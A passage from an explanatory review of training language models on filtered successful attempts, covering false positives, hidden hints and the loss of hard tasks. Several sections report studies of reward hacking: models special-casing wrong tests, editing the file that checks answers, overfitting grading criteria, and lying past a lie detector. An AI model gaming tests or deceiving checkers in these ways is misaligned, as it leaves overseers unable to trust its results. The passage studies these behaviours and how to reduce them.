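Zhang also checked whether the models made their characteristic errors before training. For 11 recurring wrong outputs, Zhang took new samples from the untrained models and kept the false positives, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Nine of the 11 outputs were at least as common among these as among the trained models' false positives. Zhang's exploratory conclusion is that training selected errors the models already made and didn't teach new ones.

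A preregistered follow-up trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, and the share of groups in which every pass was false didn't grow in either. The DeepSeek result is good evidence against growth over that period, but the Llama test could easily have missed a moderate increase. Both runs reused the same 250 short tasks, and larger models or longer tasks might behave differently.

The finding about untrained models matters most for success filtering. A filter applied to their attempts would keep the same wrong programs, and for some tasks it would keep nothing else. The small loss on new tasks is harder to apply to success filtering. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts pass, because every reward equals the average. With success filtering, it would learn to imitate all eight, including any false positives. Developers also often train repeatedly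 on one fixed set of filtered attempts, while Zhang's models kept producing new ones.

Like better tests, AI judges can be used to remove false positives. In a further exploratory study, Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge programs by reading them, without running them. It rated a correct program above a false positive from the small models 89% of the time (chance is 50%). When the programs were its own, it did so 62% of the time. The rate for a second strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, fell from 79% to 64%.

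The two judges did about equally badly on each other's programs, scoring between 59% and 64% in every combination. This suggests that the strong models' errors were hard to spot whichever model wrote the program, though Zhang couldn't rule out that a judge is worse at finding its own errors. A judge that cleans up a small model's training data may therefore miss many of the false positives that a stronger generator produces.

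## Did the learner see what the generator saw?

Developers often give the generator help that the learner won't have, such as the correct answer, a hint from a stronger model or an extra instruction. They then delete the help and train the learner on the generator's output. Deleting the help breaks two conditions. Random sampling protects the data from hidden causes only if they were also hidden from the generator, and Russo's guarantee holds only if the learner has all the information that shaped the generator's choices.

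### A hint that disappears

In an invented example, half of a model's attempts come with a hint that gives away most of the answer. The model can answer at once or work the problem out. Out of 2,000 attempts:

| Hint | Action | Attempts | Chance of passing | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Answers at once | 900 | 95% | 855 |
| Yes | Works it out | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| No | Answers at once | 200 | 20% | 40 |
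| No | Works it out | 800 | 60% | 480 |

The developer keeps the 1,470 successes, deletes the hints and trains a learner on the rest of the text. The generator answered at once in 61% of these attempts (895 of 1,470). A learner that copies this rate but never gets a hint passes 36% of the time, compared with 52% for the generator without a hint.

The hint is a confounder because it makes the model more likely both to answer immediately and to pass. Across all 2,000 attempts, the model passes 81% of the time when it answers immediately and 64% when it works the problem out first. But without a hint, it is three times as likely to pass when it works the problem out.

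Deleting the hint causes most of the damage. A learner that imitated every attempt, including the failures, would answer at once 55% of the time and pass 38% of the time. Filtering lowers the pass rate by another two points, because hinted attempts pass more often and so their share of the data rises from half to 65%.

If the developer had left the hints in the learner's prompts, the same filter would have been useful. A perfect imitator would then answer at once 90% of the time with a hint and 8% of the time without one. It would pass 57% of problems without a hint. Fresh attempts can also correct the misled learner. If it becomes the next generator and works without hints, two exact rounds of ordinary filtering raise its pass rate from 36% to 54%.

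### Mistaking an action for evidence

Hidden information can also distort what a model infers after it acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert that don't include what the expert was told.

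The model can predict the recordings well. Once a recording shows the expert opening the first box, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. But when the model must choose a box itself, it can only pick at random. If it then applies the same inference to its own choice, it predicts with certainty that the prize is in whichever box it picked, and it is wrong half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

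Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In causal inference, an intervention sets a variable from outside, so the variable's value carries no information about its usual causes. Let θ be the hidden fact (here, where the prize is), a the action and o the result. After watching the expert act, the model should update its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

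After acting itself, it should leave out the middle factor:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The missing factor, P(a | θ), is the chance that the expert would take action a if θ were true. The expert knows θ, so the expert's actions are evidence about it. The model chooses its own actions without access to θ, so those actions aren't evidence about θ, though their results can be, such as finding a frog.

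A second example has five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Seeing the expert pull a lever therefore multiplies by six the odds that it is the best one rather than any particular other lever. A pull that pays nothing divides those odds by three. If a model treats its own pulls as the expert's, each losing pull will therefore double its odds that the lever it pulled is the best one.

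Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each method. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong lever in two of the three runs and never tried the best one in the last ten pulls of those runs. When it treated them as interventions, it chose the best lever for at least eight of the last ten pulls in every run.

It helps if the expert says what it would do in the situations that the model itself reaches. Collecting more recordings of the expert doesn't solve the problem, and neither does using a more capable model. Ortega and colleagues regard learning from a fixed set of recordings as an open problem when some causes are hidden. Their results come from theory and small simulations, and they expect the effect to be negligible in many practical settings, where the model's observations reveal the hidden fact anyway.

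A hint about a mathematics problem can act as hidden information even when the problem statement logically implies everything in the hint. The statement already determines the answer, but a model that can't work it out is in much the same position as one that wasn't given enough information to find it.

### Showing the model the answer

STaR deliberately removes a hint before training. When the model got a question wrong, Zelikman and colleagues marked the right answer in the prompt and had the model write a rationale for it. If the new attempt ended in the right answer, they removed the hint and trained on the rationale as if the model had written it without help. They call this rationalization, and they added it because ordinary filtering provides no training examples from questions the model never solves.

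On CommonsenseQA, rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% and the share of training questions with a usable rationale from 69.7% to 86.7%. Half of the increase in usable rationales came from questions for which the model still needed the correct answer marked, and half from questions it had learned to answer without the mark.

Accuracy on GSM8K was 10.7% with rationalization and 10.1% without it, a difference of only about eight test questions, and the run with rationalization also had ten more rounds of training. In arithmetic, rationalization mainly sped up learning. One round of training with rationalization raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. Without it, the model made little progress on longer numbers until it had mastered shorter ones.

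Rationalization avoids the main danger in the invented example, where the hint let the generator skip the work. Zelikman and colleagues asked for a rationale in the usual style, so the learner had reasoning to copy. For arithmetic, the same written steps also lead to the sum whether or not the model knows it beforehand. Everyday questions are riskier, because a model can often justify an answer it couldn't have found. Zelikman and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened, and they left open exactly why rationalization helps.

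A related method, self-distillation, also gives one copy of a model extra information. In the version that Robert and Qader (2026) review in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, the student writes an attempt. The teacher is the same model with a reference solution in its prompt, and it gives its own probabilities for each next word of the attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Robert and Qader warn that a teacher with too much information can teach shortcuts that don't work at test time. They cite losses of up to 17% on models already trained to reason at length.

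Giving the teacher only the final answer can also teach the student too little. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) used math problems that require calculations in base 9. When the teacher had a full reference solution, up to 89% of the student's calculations were in base 9 after training, depending on how closely the teacher's weights followed the student's. When the teacher had only the final answer, the share stayed below 4% in every version. Having the answer didn't lead the teacher to work in base 9, so the student had no example of it to copy.

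Learners don't seem to start mentioning hints they can't see. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) searched for words such as "hint" and "secret" in text that models wrote with access to privileged information. These words became more common in that text during training, but the student without that information didn't use them meaningfully more often at test time. However, a word search can't detect reliance on a hint that the text never mentions, as in the invented example, where the learner just answers too quickly.

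### Hints inside the reasoning

Another way to use a hint is to leave it in the text that the learner imitates. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking wrote solutions to competition problems, and Gemini 2.5, acting as a tutor, compared them with a human-written reference solution. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the learner, trained on the finished text.

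Their method, SPLICE, repairs an attempt while the generator is still working on the problem:

1. The generator writes a solution, and the tutor checks it against the reference.
2. If the solution is wrong, the tutor finds the last paragraph of the reasoning that made progress and deletes everything after it.
3. The tutor writes a hint, which may only name the next goal or, after repeated failures, may carry out the step where the generator is stuck.
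4. The tutor rewrites the hint in the generator's own style, so that it looks like the generator's own thought.
5. The generator continues from there. For the next 200 tokens, it can't end its reasoning or use words such as "wait" and "but", because in early runs it often used them to dismiss the hint.

The method produced accepted solutions to 2,130 of 2,500 problems, and 1,362 of those solutions contained at least one hint. Mahdavi and colleagues removed 121 with technical faults and trained the learner on the rest. They compared it with two other learners. One was trained on the generator's unedited attempts, right or wrong. The other was trained by ordinary success filtering, using only the 768 attempts that had succeeded without hints.

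| Training data | AIME accuracy | Average proof score (out of 7) | Proofs scoring 6 or more, out of 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unedited attempts | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Unaided successes only | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| SPLICE, before removing faults | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

SPLICE's gains over the unedited attempts are larger than chance would explain on both tests. Its lead over success filtering is clear on AIME, but the 95% interval for its lead in average proof score runs from −0.01 to +0.23, which includes zero. SPLICE also had more than twice as many solutions to train on as success filtering, including solutions to problems that the generator had failed unaided, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hints.

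The learner also imitated the hints. At test time it had no tutor, yet it wrote hint-like passages to itself in 30.5% of its proof attempts and 22.2% of its AIME attempts, even though hints made up only about 4% of the training text. Learners trained without hints never wrote such passages.

Self-delusion could occur here. In the training text, the generator had seen a correct solution before writing each hint, so a hint was good evidence about the right next step. The learner writes its own hints without having seen a solution. If it relies on them as much as the training text would justify, it will follow its own guesses too confidently. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't test this prediction, which comes from the causal argument.

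One of their measurements suggests that the learner isn't simply following its own hints. They counted the tokens at which the learner was very uncertain about what to write next. Training roughly halved the rate of such tokens in most of the learner's text, from 7.7 to 3.6 per thousand, but doubled it just after a self-written hint, from 17.3 to 35.0. The learner seems to consider several options at these points. However, uncertainty about the next word doesn't show how much the learner relies on the hint.

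The self-written hints may not explain the better scores. Proof attempts that contained hints scored half a point higher on average, but mostly because the learner wrote hints on problems it could only just solve. Among attempts at the same problem, the advantage fell to 0.16 points. Excluding the hints from the training loss would test their effect more directly, but Mahdavi and colleagues haven't run that experiment.

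Too much help from the tutor did some harm. In 219 of the solutions, the tutor had given its strongest hints but the generator still made no progress. When Mahdavi and colleagues removed these solutions, the learner finished 927 of its 1,440 proof attempts without being cut off, up from 820, though its scores hardly changed.

Mahdavi and colleagues also discuss the 17% loss that Kaur and colleagues reported from self-distillation. As Mahdavi and colleagues describe it, a teacher that knows the solution discourages the words a reasoning model uses to stop and correct itself. The student still needs to explore, even though such a teacher doesn't. Self-distillation did help models that hadn't been trained for long reasoning, and the SPLICE learner hadn't had that training either. SPLICE also left most of the reasoning to a generator that hadn't seen the solution. Mahdavi and colleagues can't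 tell which of these differences protected their learner.

### Honest solutions written under a dishonest prompt

The hidden information can also be an instruction. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether a model could learn to cheat from training examples that were all honest, when the instruction used to generate them had been deleted.

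They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program had to include a special case that returned the wrong expected output for that particular input. Azarbal and colleagues count any such special case as a hack. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Generate solutions under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its program. Under this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks.
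2. Draw up to ten solutions per problem and keep an honest one. A second model judged which solutions were hacks, and the researchers also inspected the results themselves.
3. Delete the system prompt and fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples.

The fine-tuned model hacked new problems of the same kind significantly more often than it had before training. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training examples, hacking fell. The increase appeared only when the learner was trained without the system prompt that had shaped the text, so filtering for honest solutions didn't cause it by itself.

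The reasoning that the model wrote before each program probably carried the effect. The model mentioned the tests in half of the kept examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, asked for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, the model noticed that a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. It considered adding a condition to get around the problem, then wrote an honest program.

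Here is an invented example of how such text could raise hacking. Suppose a model discusses the tests in 50% of its attempts with the cheating prompt and 10% without it. With or without the prompt, it hacks in 40% of the attempts that discuss the tests and 5% of those that don't. Its overall hacking rate without the prompt is therefore 8.5%. Of the honest attempts written with the prompt, 39% discuss the tests. If a learner trained on those honest attempts comes to discuss the tests equally often, but the 40% and 5% hacking rates stay the same, it will hack in 18.5% of its attempts.

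A model that perfectly imitated the honest attempts would never hack, however much it discussed the tests. Since hacking increased, the model must have copied the reasoning more readily than the decision not to hack that followed. One commenter on the experiment similarly suggested that the training changes the model's reasoning more than its final answers, and that the model then keeps its answers consistent with its reasoning.

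Commenters and the researchers themselves suggested several other explanations:

- **Missed hacks.** The judging model may have let some hacks through. It did miss two or three, which the researchers found and removed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and nobody had to judge whether a program was a hack.
- **Selection of problems.** Some problems offer little opportunity to hack. If the filter removed the problems on which hacking comes naturally, the remaining examples would come mostly from problems on which even a model inclined to hack ends up honest. This is the explanation closest to collider bias. But with ten attempts per problem, few problems drop out. Even if the model hacks a problem 80% of the time, it has an 89% chance of producing at least one honest solution.
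- **Subliminal learning.** A model can sometimes pass on a trait through text that appears unrelated to it, mainly to other copies of the same model. The researchers raised this possibility themselves and tested it by training other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it did in every model, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.
- **Ordinary prompt distillation.** Developers already delete a prompt on purpose when they want a model to behave as if the prompt were still there. From this point of view, the surprise is only that the effect survived a filter that removed every example of the behaviour the prompt asked for.

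The effect also depended on the model. Training on these examples without the prompt raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. A plausible reason is that a model that already reasons about hacking learns less from the reasoning in the examples than from their honest endings.

Training on the programs without the reasoning would show whether the effect depends on the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be a valuable test but hadn't run it. They also think the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack their tests today. But the experiment shows that training can leave a learner more inclined to cheat even when the filter sorts every outcome correctly.

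### Reversing the prompts

Adding a bad instruction after the attempts are generated might make a model better, if deleting one makes it worse. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. They generate attempts under a neutral prompt or one that discourages bad behaviour, then train on those attempts under a prompt that permits or requests it. Training on good attempts teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt allows otherwise, while training on bad attempts ties the bad behaviour to a prompt that permits or requests it.

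*Countdown-Code* supports the second half of this reasoning. In that 2026 study, researchers trained two Qwen models on number puzzles that a model could pass by editing the file that checked its answer. With an extra sentence in the training prompt, both models learned to exploit this loophole nearly every time. When the researchers removed the sentence at test time, the cheating almost disappeared.

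One of the recontextualization experiments is close to success filtering with a bad checker. Users told GPT-4.1-mini how they would judge its response, for example by counting keywords, and the reward measured only that. The researchers drew 50 responses to each request, kept the best-scoring one and fine-tuned the model on it. On its own, this training made the model exploit the criteria more. When the researchers added a sentence to the training prompts telling the model to overfit to the criteria, it exploited them less after training than before.

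The generation and training prompts had to differ. When the researchers used the same prompt for both, exploitation rose whether that prompt encouraged it, discouraged it or didn't mention it. The sentence also had to be relevant, but it didn't have to be specific. A general request to overfit worked better than a description of the exact trick, so a developer may not need to know in advance how a checker will fail.

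The researchers also used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that favoured lies if a lie detector missed them. When the detector caught 70% of lies, recontextualization led to less deception than ordinary training and a higher score on the real goal. When it caught 95%, recontextualization no longer had an advantage:

| Training | Deceptive responses | Score on the real goal |
|---|---|---|
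| Before training | 11.2% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 1.90 |
| Recontextualized | 6.0% | 1.71 |

The difference in deception could be due to chance. Still, these results suggest that recontextualization is most useful when the checker is poor, and may make results slightly worse when it is good. The 2026 conference version also applies the method to sycophancy and to models overwriting the code that evaluates them, and finds that it prevents both.

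Recontextualization trains a model on examples in which the response often doesn't follow the prompt. In the lie-detector experiment, every training prompt told the model to lie, but only about a quarter of the responses were deceptive at the start. Such examples could teach a model that it doesn't have to follow instructions, and the researchers measured a small decline in instruction-following with the weaker detector. They haven't established whether the benefit lasts through much longer training.

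## Which tasks and attempts does the filter remove?

Success filtering removes every failed attempt, including much of the data on hard tasks. In the earlier example, hard tasks fell from half of the attempts to 30%. A task that the generator never solves disappears altogether. These gaps could do harm even if every remaining attempt is sound. A learner trained on few hard examples may put too much or too little work into hard tasks. If its training data rarely includes mistakes, it also gets little practice at recovering from them.

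### Long attempts and failure

The length of software agents' attempts is an example of how a changed mix of tasks can mislead. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared the successes and failures of three agents on two sets of real software bugs. Failed attempts were longer in every comparison, by 12.6% to 82.5%. The researchers suggested that developers could save computation by stopping failing attempts early.

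Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, repeated the comparison with 19 agents built on models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly every agent had attempted each of the same 500 bugs once, for a total of 9,374 attempts. Failed attempts were again longer than successful ones for every agent, by 14% to 112%.

They then compared successful and failed attempts at the same bug, using the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others didn't. Successful attempts averaged 44.0 steps, compared with 39.6 for failed ones, and were longer on 263 of the 416 bugs.

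Difficulty explains how both results can be true. Every agent took more steps on harder bugs, and hard bugs account for most of the failures. An invented example with a single agent shows the effect:

| Task | Outcome | Attempts | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Passes | 90 | 30 |
| Easy | Fails | 10 | 25 |
| Hard | Passes | 20 | 60 |
| Hard | Fails | 80 | 55 |

On both easy and hard tasks, successes average five more steps than failures. But most successes come from easy tasks and most failures from hard ones, so overall, successes average 35 steps and failures 52. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

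Unlike in the example, the real attempts at each bug came from different agents, so the agents' ability may explain the result. If strong agents habitually take 50 steps and weak ones 40, successes will be longer on most bugs even if the extra steps achieve nothing. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge this problem. They had only one attempt by each agent at each bug, so they couldn't compare an agent's successes with its own failures on the same bug.

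*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) groups repeated attempts by one agent at one task, which holds both ability and difficulty constant. But it uses the groups to measure how consistently an agent behaves, not whether longer attempts succeed more often. Extra steps in a successful attempt also aren't always careful work. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study, AgentLens, which found that many passing attempts succeeded through brittle trial and error.

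### What a learner could conclude from short successes

In the invented example, the generator averages 43 steps across all attempts and 35 across the kept ones. Training on the kept attempts wouldn't harm a learner that can tell easy tasks from hard ones. It would take 30 steps on easy tasks and 60 on hard ones, slightly more than the generator's averages of 29.5 and 56. A learner that can't tell them apart would make shorter attempts at everything, and might submit its work too early on hard tasks.

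The changed mix of tasks causes this error. If the developer weights the kept attempts so that hard tasks again make up half of the data, the average rises from 35 steps to 45, slightly above the generator's. Discarding all attempts above a certain length can make the problem worse, because it removes successes on the hardest tasks first. Keeping the shortest successes for each task, as Nguyen and Trinh did with their puzzles, at least keeps the hard tasks in the data.

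This is a prediction about training, but Mehtiyev and Assunção described the attempts of existing agents and didn't train a model. They also found that agents that read more code before their first edit fixed more bugs (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents). So did agents that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50), although one agent fixed 78% of the bugs with almost no testing. But each agent behaved much the same way on simple and complex bugs. One began editing immediately on every bug, while another always waited for about ten steps. The correlations therefore compare strong agents with weak ones, and don't show that a weak agent would improve by copying the strong agents' habits.

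Every agent in the study failed to fix the same 55 of the 500 bugs. Filtering these agents' attempts for success would therefore leave no examples of how to fix such bugs, however many attempts the developer collected. Twelve of the 55 needed changes to at most ten lines in a single file. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agents' attempts at these 12 and found that the agents had identified the right file every time, but in ten cases had misjudged where or how broadly to make the fix. In one case, a plotting program doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it. The agent edited four files that control the display, when the solution was a three-line change to the code that saves the figure.

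### Training with and without the wrong answers

In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the effect on a trained model. They wanted a reasoning model to write less on easy problems. The model wrote a reasoning trace for each of 1,000 problems, and they split each trace at phrases such as "wait". They then found how many of these pieces, starting from the first, a second model needed to reach the right answer. This second model had not been trained to reason at length. If it needed none, they replaced the trace with a short statement that no deep thinking was necessary. If it needed a few, they kept only those. If it failed even with all of them, they kept the whole trace.

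Only 421 of the 1,000 original traces reached the right answer. Fan and colleagues trained one copy of the model on the full set and another on those 421, then tested both on two mathematics competitions.

| Training data | AIME25 score | Tokens per answer | HMMT25 score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 22,000 | 40.0 | 25,800 |
| All 1,000 traces | 50.0 | 7,500 | 53.3 | 15,600 |
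| 421 correct traces | 43.3 | 8,100 | 33.3 | 9,300 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss of variety in the filtered data. The standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 in the correct one, because filtering had removed many long attempts at difficult problems. The model trained on all traces wrote about twice as much on HMMT25, the harder test for the original model, as on AIME25, while the model trained on correct traces wrote only 15% more. This fits the prediction that a model trained on successes adjusts its effort too little. But the original model wrote only 17% more on HMMT25, so training on correct traces may have failed to increase the adjustment rather than reduced it.

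The full set was more than twice as large as the filtered one, so its advantage may be partly due to having more data. In a separate test on another model, Fan and colleagues found that doubling the training set from 500 examples to 1,000 raised the score only from 50.0 to 52.5. Size may therefore matter little here, but it would have been fairer to compare the filtered set with a random 421 of the 1,000 traces. There was also only one trace per problem, so removing a wrong answer removed the problem too. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of losing failed attempts from the effect of losing hard tasks.

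The gaps in the table could also be due to chance. Each competition has 30 problems, and the scores appear to be based on one answer per problem. If so, the gaps are two problems on AIME25 and six on HMMT25. The main results average 16 answers per problem, and in those Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 59.4 on AIME25 and 32.7 on HMMT25 after training with the full method. The table probably shows the same model, since the scores before training are close. The full set would have no advantage on HMMT25 if its score there were 32.7 instead of 53.3.

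*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) gives stronger evidence that variety matters. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on programming problems that it solved at most twice in 64 attempts, so easy problems couldn't crowd out hard ones. In one method, the model listed several approaches to a problem, then wrote a solution using each. Before training, the researchers deleted the instruction to use a given approach. The table shows the percentage of similarly hard test problems that each model solved at least once, averaged over two benchmarks.

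| Training data | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary correct solutions, from 4 attempts per problem | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary correct solutions, from 64 attempts per problem | 0.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Varied wrong solutions, from 4 attempts per problem | 1.1 | 5.4 | 14.8 |
| Varied correct solutions, from 4 attempts per problem | 1.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 |

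Training on wrong solutions that tried different approaches improved the model more than training on ordinary correct ones. Among the varied solutions, though, the correct ones worked better, so being wrong did not itself make a solution more useful. The amount of data may again partly explain the first result, because nearly all attempts at such problems fail, and the set of wrong solutions was probably much larger than the ordinary correct sets.

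### Keeping tasks with mixed results

One practical response is to choose tasks by how often the generator solves them. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, did this for a software agent:

1. Two strong models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempted each bug between 3 and 12 times.
2. The researchers discarded the failures, any attempt longer than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens, and any with invalid commands.
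3. They kept the remaining successes only for bugs that had produced both successes and failures.
4. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on what was left.

The last filter removes only the bugs that the generators fixed every time, because the bugs they never fixed had already dropped out. When every attempt at a bug passes, filtering for success can't favour good actions over bad ones. Removing these always-fixed bugs gives harder bugs a larger share of the data, which still contains no failed attempts.

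The trained model fixed 57.8% of the test bugs, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on a random sample of all the successes. This comparison changed the choice of tasks without adding failed attempts, so it supports the idea that the mix of tasks matters. But the gain was only 3.6 points, and Slinko and colleagues found that two runs of the same model on this benchmark can differ by up to 4.8 points.

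The gain also doesn't show that the model learned fewer false connections. If too many easy successes had taught it to stop early, the better mix should have lengthened its attempts, but their average length barely changed (93.6 turns with the filter, 94.6 without). The model may have improved because it learned more from harder bugs.

Reinforcement learning raised the average attempt length to 111 turns and the success rate to 61.4%. Imitating successes may have made the model submit too soon before this stage, but the turn limit alone could also explain the shorter attempts. The fine-tuning data excluded attempts of more than 100 turns, while reinforcement learning allowed 150.

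Song and colleagues also tested the work from attempts that ended before the agent submitted anything. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of attempts ended this way because they ran out of time, turns or tokens. In 24.3% of those attempts, the agent had already fixed the bug. A filter that requires a submission would discard these fixes.

Other developers adjust the mix differently. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), a paper on training models for robots and other physical agents, keeps tasks with mixed results and a controlled share of easy ones, but drops tasks that the model never solves. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives harder mathematics problems more attempts, for example 2, then 10, then 100, which keeps some hard tasks that the filter would otherwise remove. But the calculation by Rao and colleagues implies that a success found only after many attempts is more likely to be a false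 positive.

### Keeping the failures but not their mistakes

Slinko and colleagues propose Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, which uses failed attempts in training. A critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, read 5,000 failed attempts to fix software bugs and labelled each step as good, unnecessary or harmful. The harmful steps stayed in the text but didn't count in the training loss. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao and colleagues masked bad steps in the same way, but used error messages instead of a critic to find them.

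Slinko and colleagues combined these attempts with 5,000 successful ones, in which every step counted. They tested each trained model seven times.

| Training data | Attempts | Bugs fixed, average run | Bugs fixed at least once in seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 5,000 | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Failures only | 5,000 | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Failures, harmful steps masked | 5,000 | 29.7% | 43.2% |
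| Both | 10,000 | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Both, harmful steps masked in failures | 10,000 | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both, harmful steps masked throughout | 10,000 | 29.4% | 41.2% |

The figures for training on failures alone combine several runs. Before training, the model fixed 7.0% of the bugs, so it learned a great deal even from a stronger agent's failed attempts. Slinko and colleagues distinguish two benefits of imitating a stronger model's successes. The learner picks up better reasoning and tool use, which failures also contain, and it learns to prefer actions that lead to a fix, which it can learn only from successes.

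The new method beat plain filtering by 1.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3), but it also used twice as many attempts. The extra data can't fully explain the gain, because adding the same failures without masking lowered the score. But Slinko and colleagues didn't compare the method with training on 10,000 successes, so the result doesn't show that a failed attempt is as useful as another successful one.

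The last column suggests that adding failures didn't extend the range of bugs the model could fix. Over seven runs, the new method and plain filtering each fixed 45.8% of the bugs at least once. The model had become more reliable on bugs it could already fix. If the main harm of filtering were the loss of hard tasks, adding failures should have helped most on bugs that the model trained with plain filtering never fixed.

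Masking harmful steps in the successes as well reduced the score from 32.2% to 29.4%. This is evidence against the view that bad steps in successful attempts do much damage, since removing them from the loss should have helped. But the critic's errors may also explain the drop. Compared with human labels for 444 steps, the critic found only 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not. It may have masked useful steps in successful attempts, such as exploring a file that turned out to matter.

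None of these tests measured spurious dependence. The clearest result comes from comparing masked and unmasked failures, which used the same attempts. Masking added about one point, probably by making the model less likely to repeat mistakes from the failed attempts. Ordinary success filtering would have removed those attempts anyway.

### Joining wrong attempts to right ones

Trajectory Fusion puts failed and successful reasoning into the same training example. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. Each training example ended with a correct solution. One or more wrong solutions could come before it, each followed by a fixed phrase acknowledging the error. The learner trained on the whole example, including the wrong solutions, whereas Step Rejection Fine-Tuning masks the mistakes.

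The number of wrong solutions in an example is the share of attempts that failed, multiplied by the number of different wrong answers and by a constant, then rounded down and capped. If the constant is 1 and 12 of the 16 attempts fail with five different answers, the example includes three wrong solutions (0.75 × 5 = 3.75, rounded down). If all 12 gave the same answer, it includes none (0.75 × 1 = 0.75, rounded down) and is the same as in plain filtering.

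Deng and colleagues compared this with plain filtering, using the same problems and correct solutions. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Learner | Training examples | Plain filtering | Trajectory Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 15,000 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 100,000 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 15,000 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 100,000 | 50.2 | 52.3 |

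The method helped in every case, but its examples are longer, so the learner trained on more reasoning per problem. The gains were smaller with 100,000 examples, as expected if part of the benefit came from extra data.

Another experiment kept the average number of wrong solutions per example at 1.13. Wrong solutions with different answers gave 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% for wrong solutions that repeated the most common error. The content of the failures therefore seems to matter as well as their number, though the two sets may have differed in length.

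The trained model may also do better because it can write a wrong solution, reject it and try again within a single answer. Reflective phrases became more frequent as training went on. Recovering from mistakes this way would be a real skill, but plain filtering teaches it only when a successful attempt includes a recovery. It is different from relying less on misleading features, and Deng and colleagues didn't test whether the model does that.

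An automatic checker with access to the right answer determined where each admission of error went in the training examples. The model has no such checker when it solves a new problem, so it has to detect its own mistakes. It could also learn to flag correct work as mistaken. The higher scores suggest that any such harm was smaller than the benefit.

Trajectory Fusion restores failed attempts only for problems that the generator solved at least once, because each example has to end with a correct solution. In the problem collection that Deng and colleagues analysed, the generator was nearly always wrong on about 18% of the problems, and many of those would still be missing from the training data.
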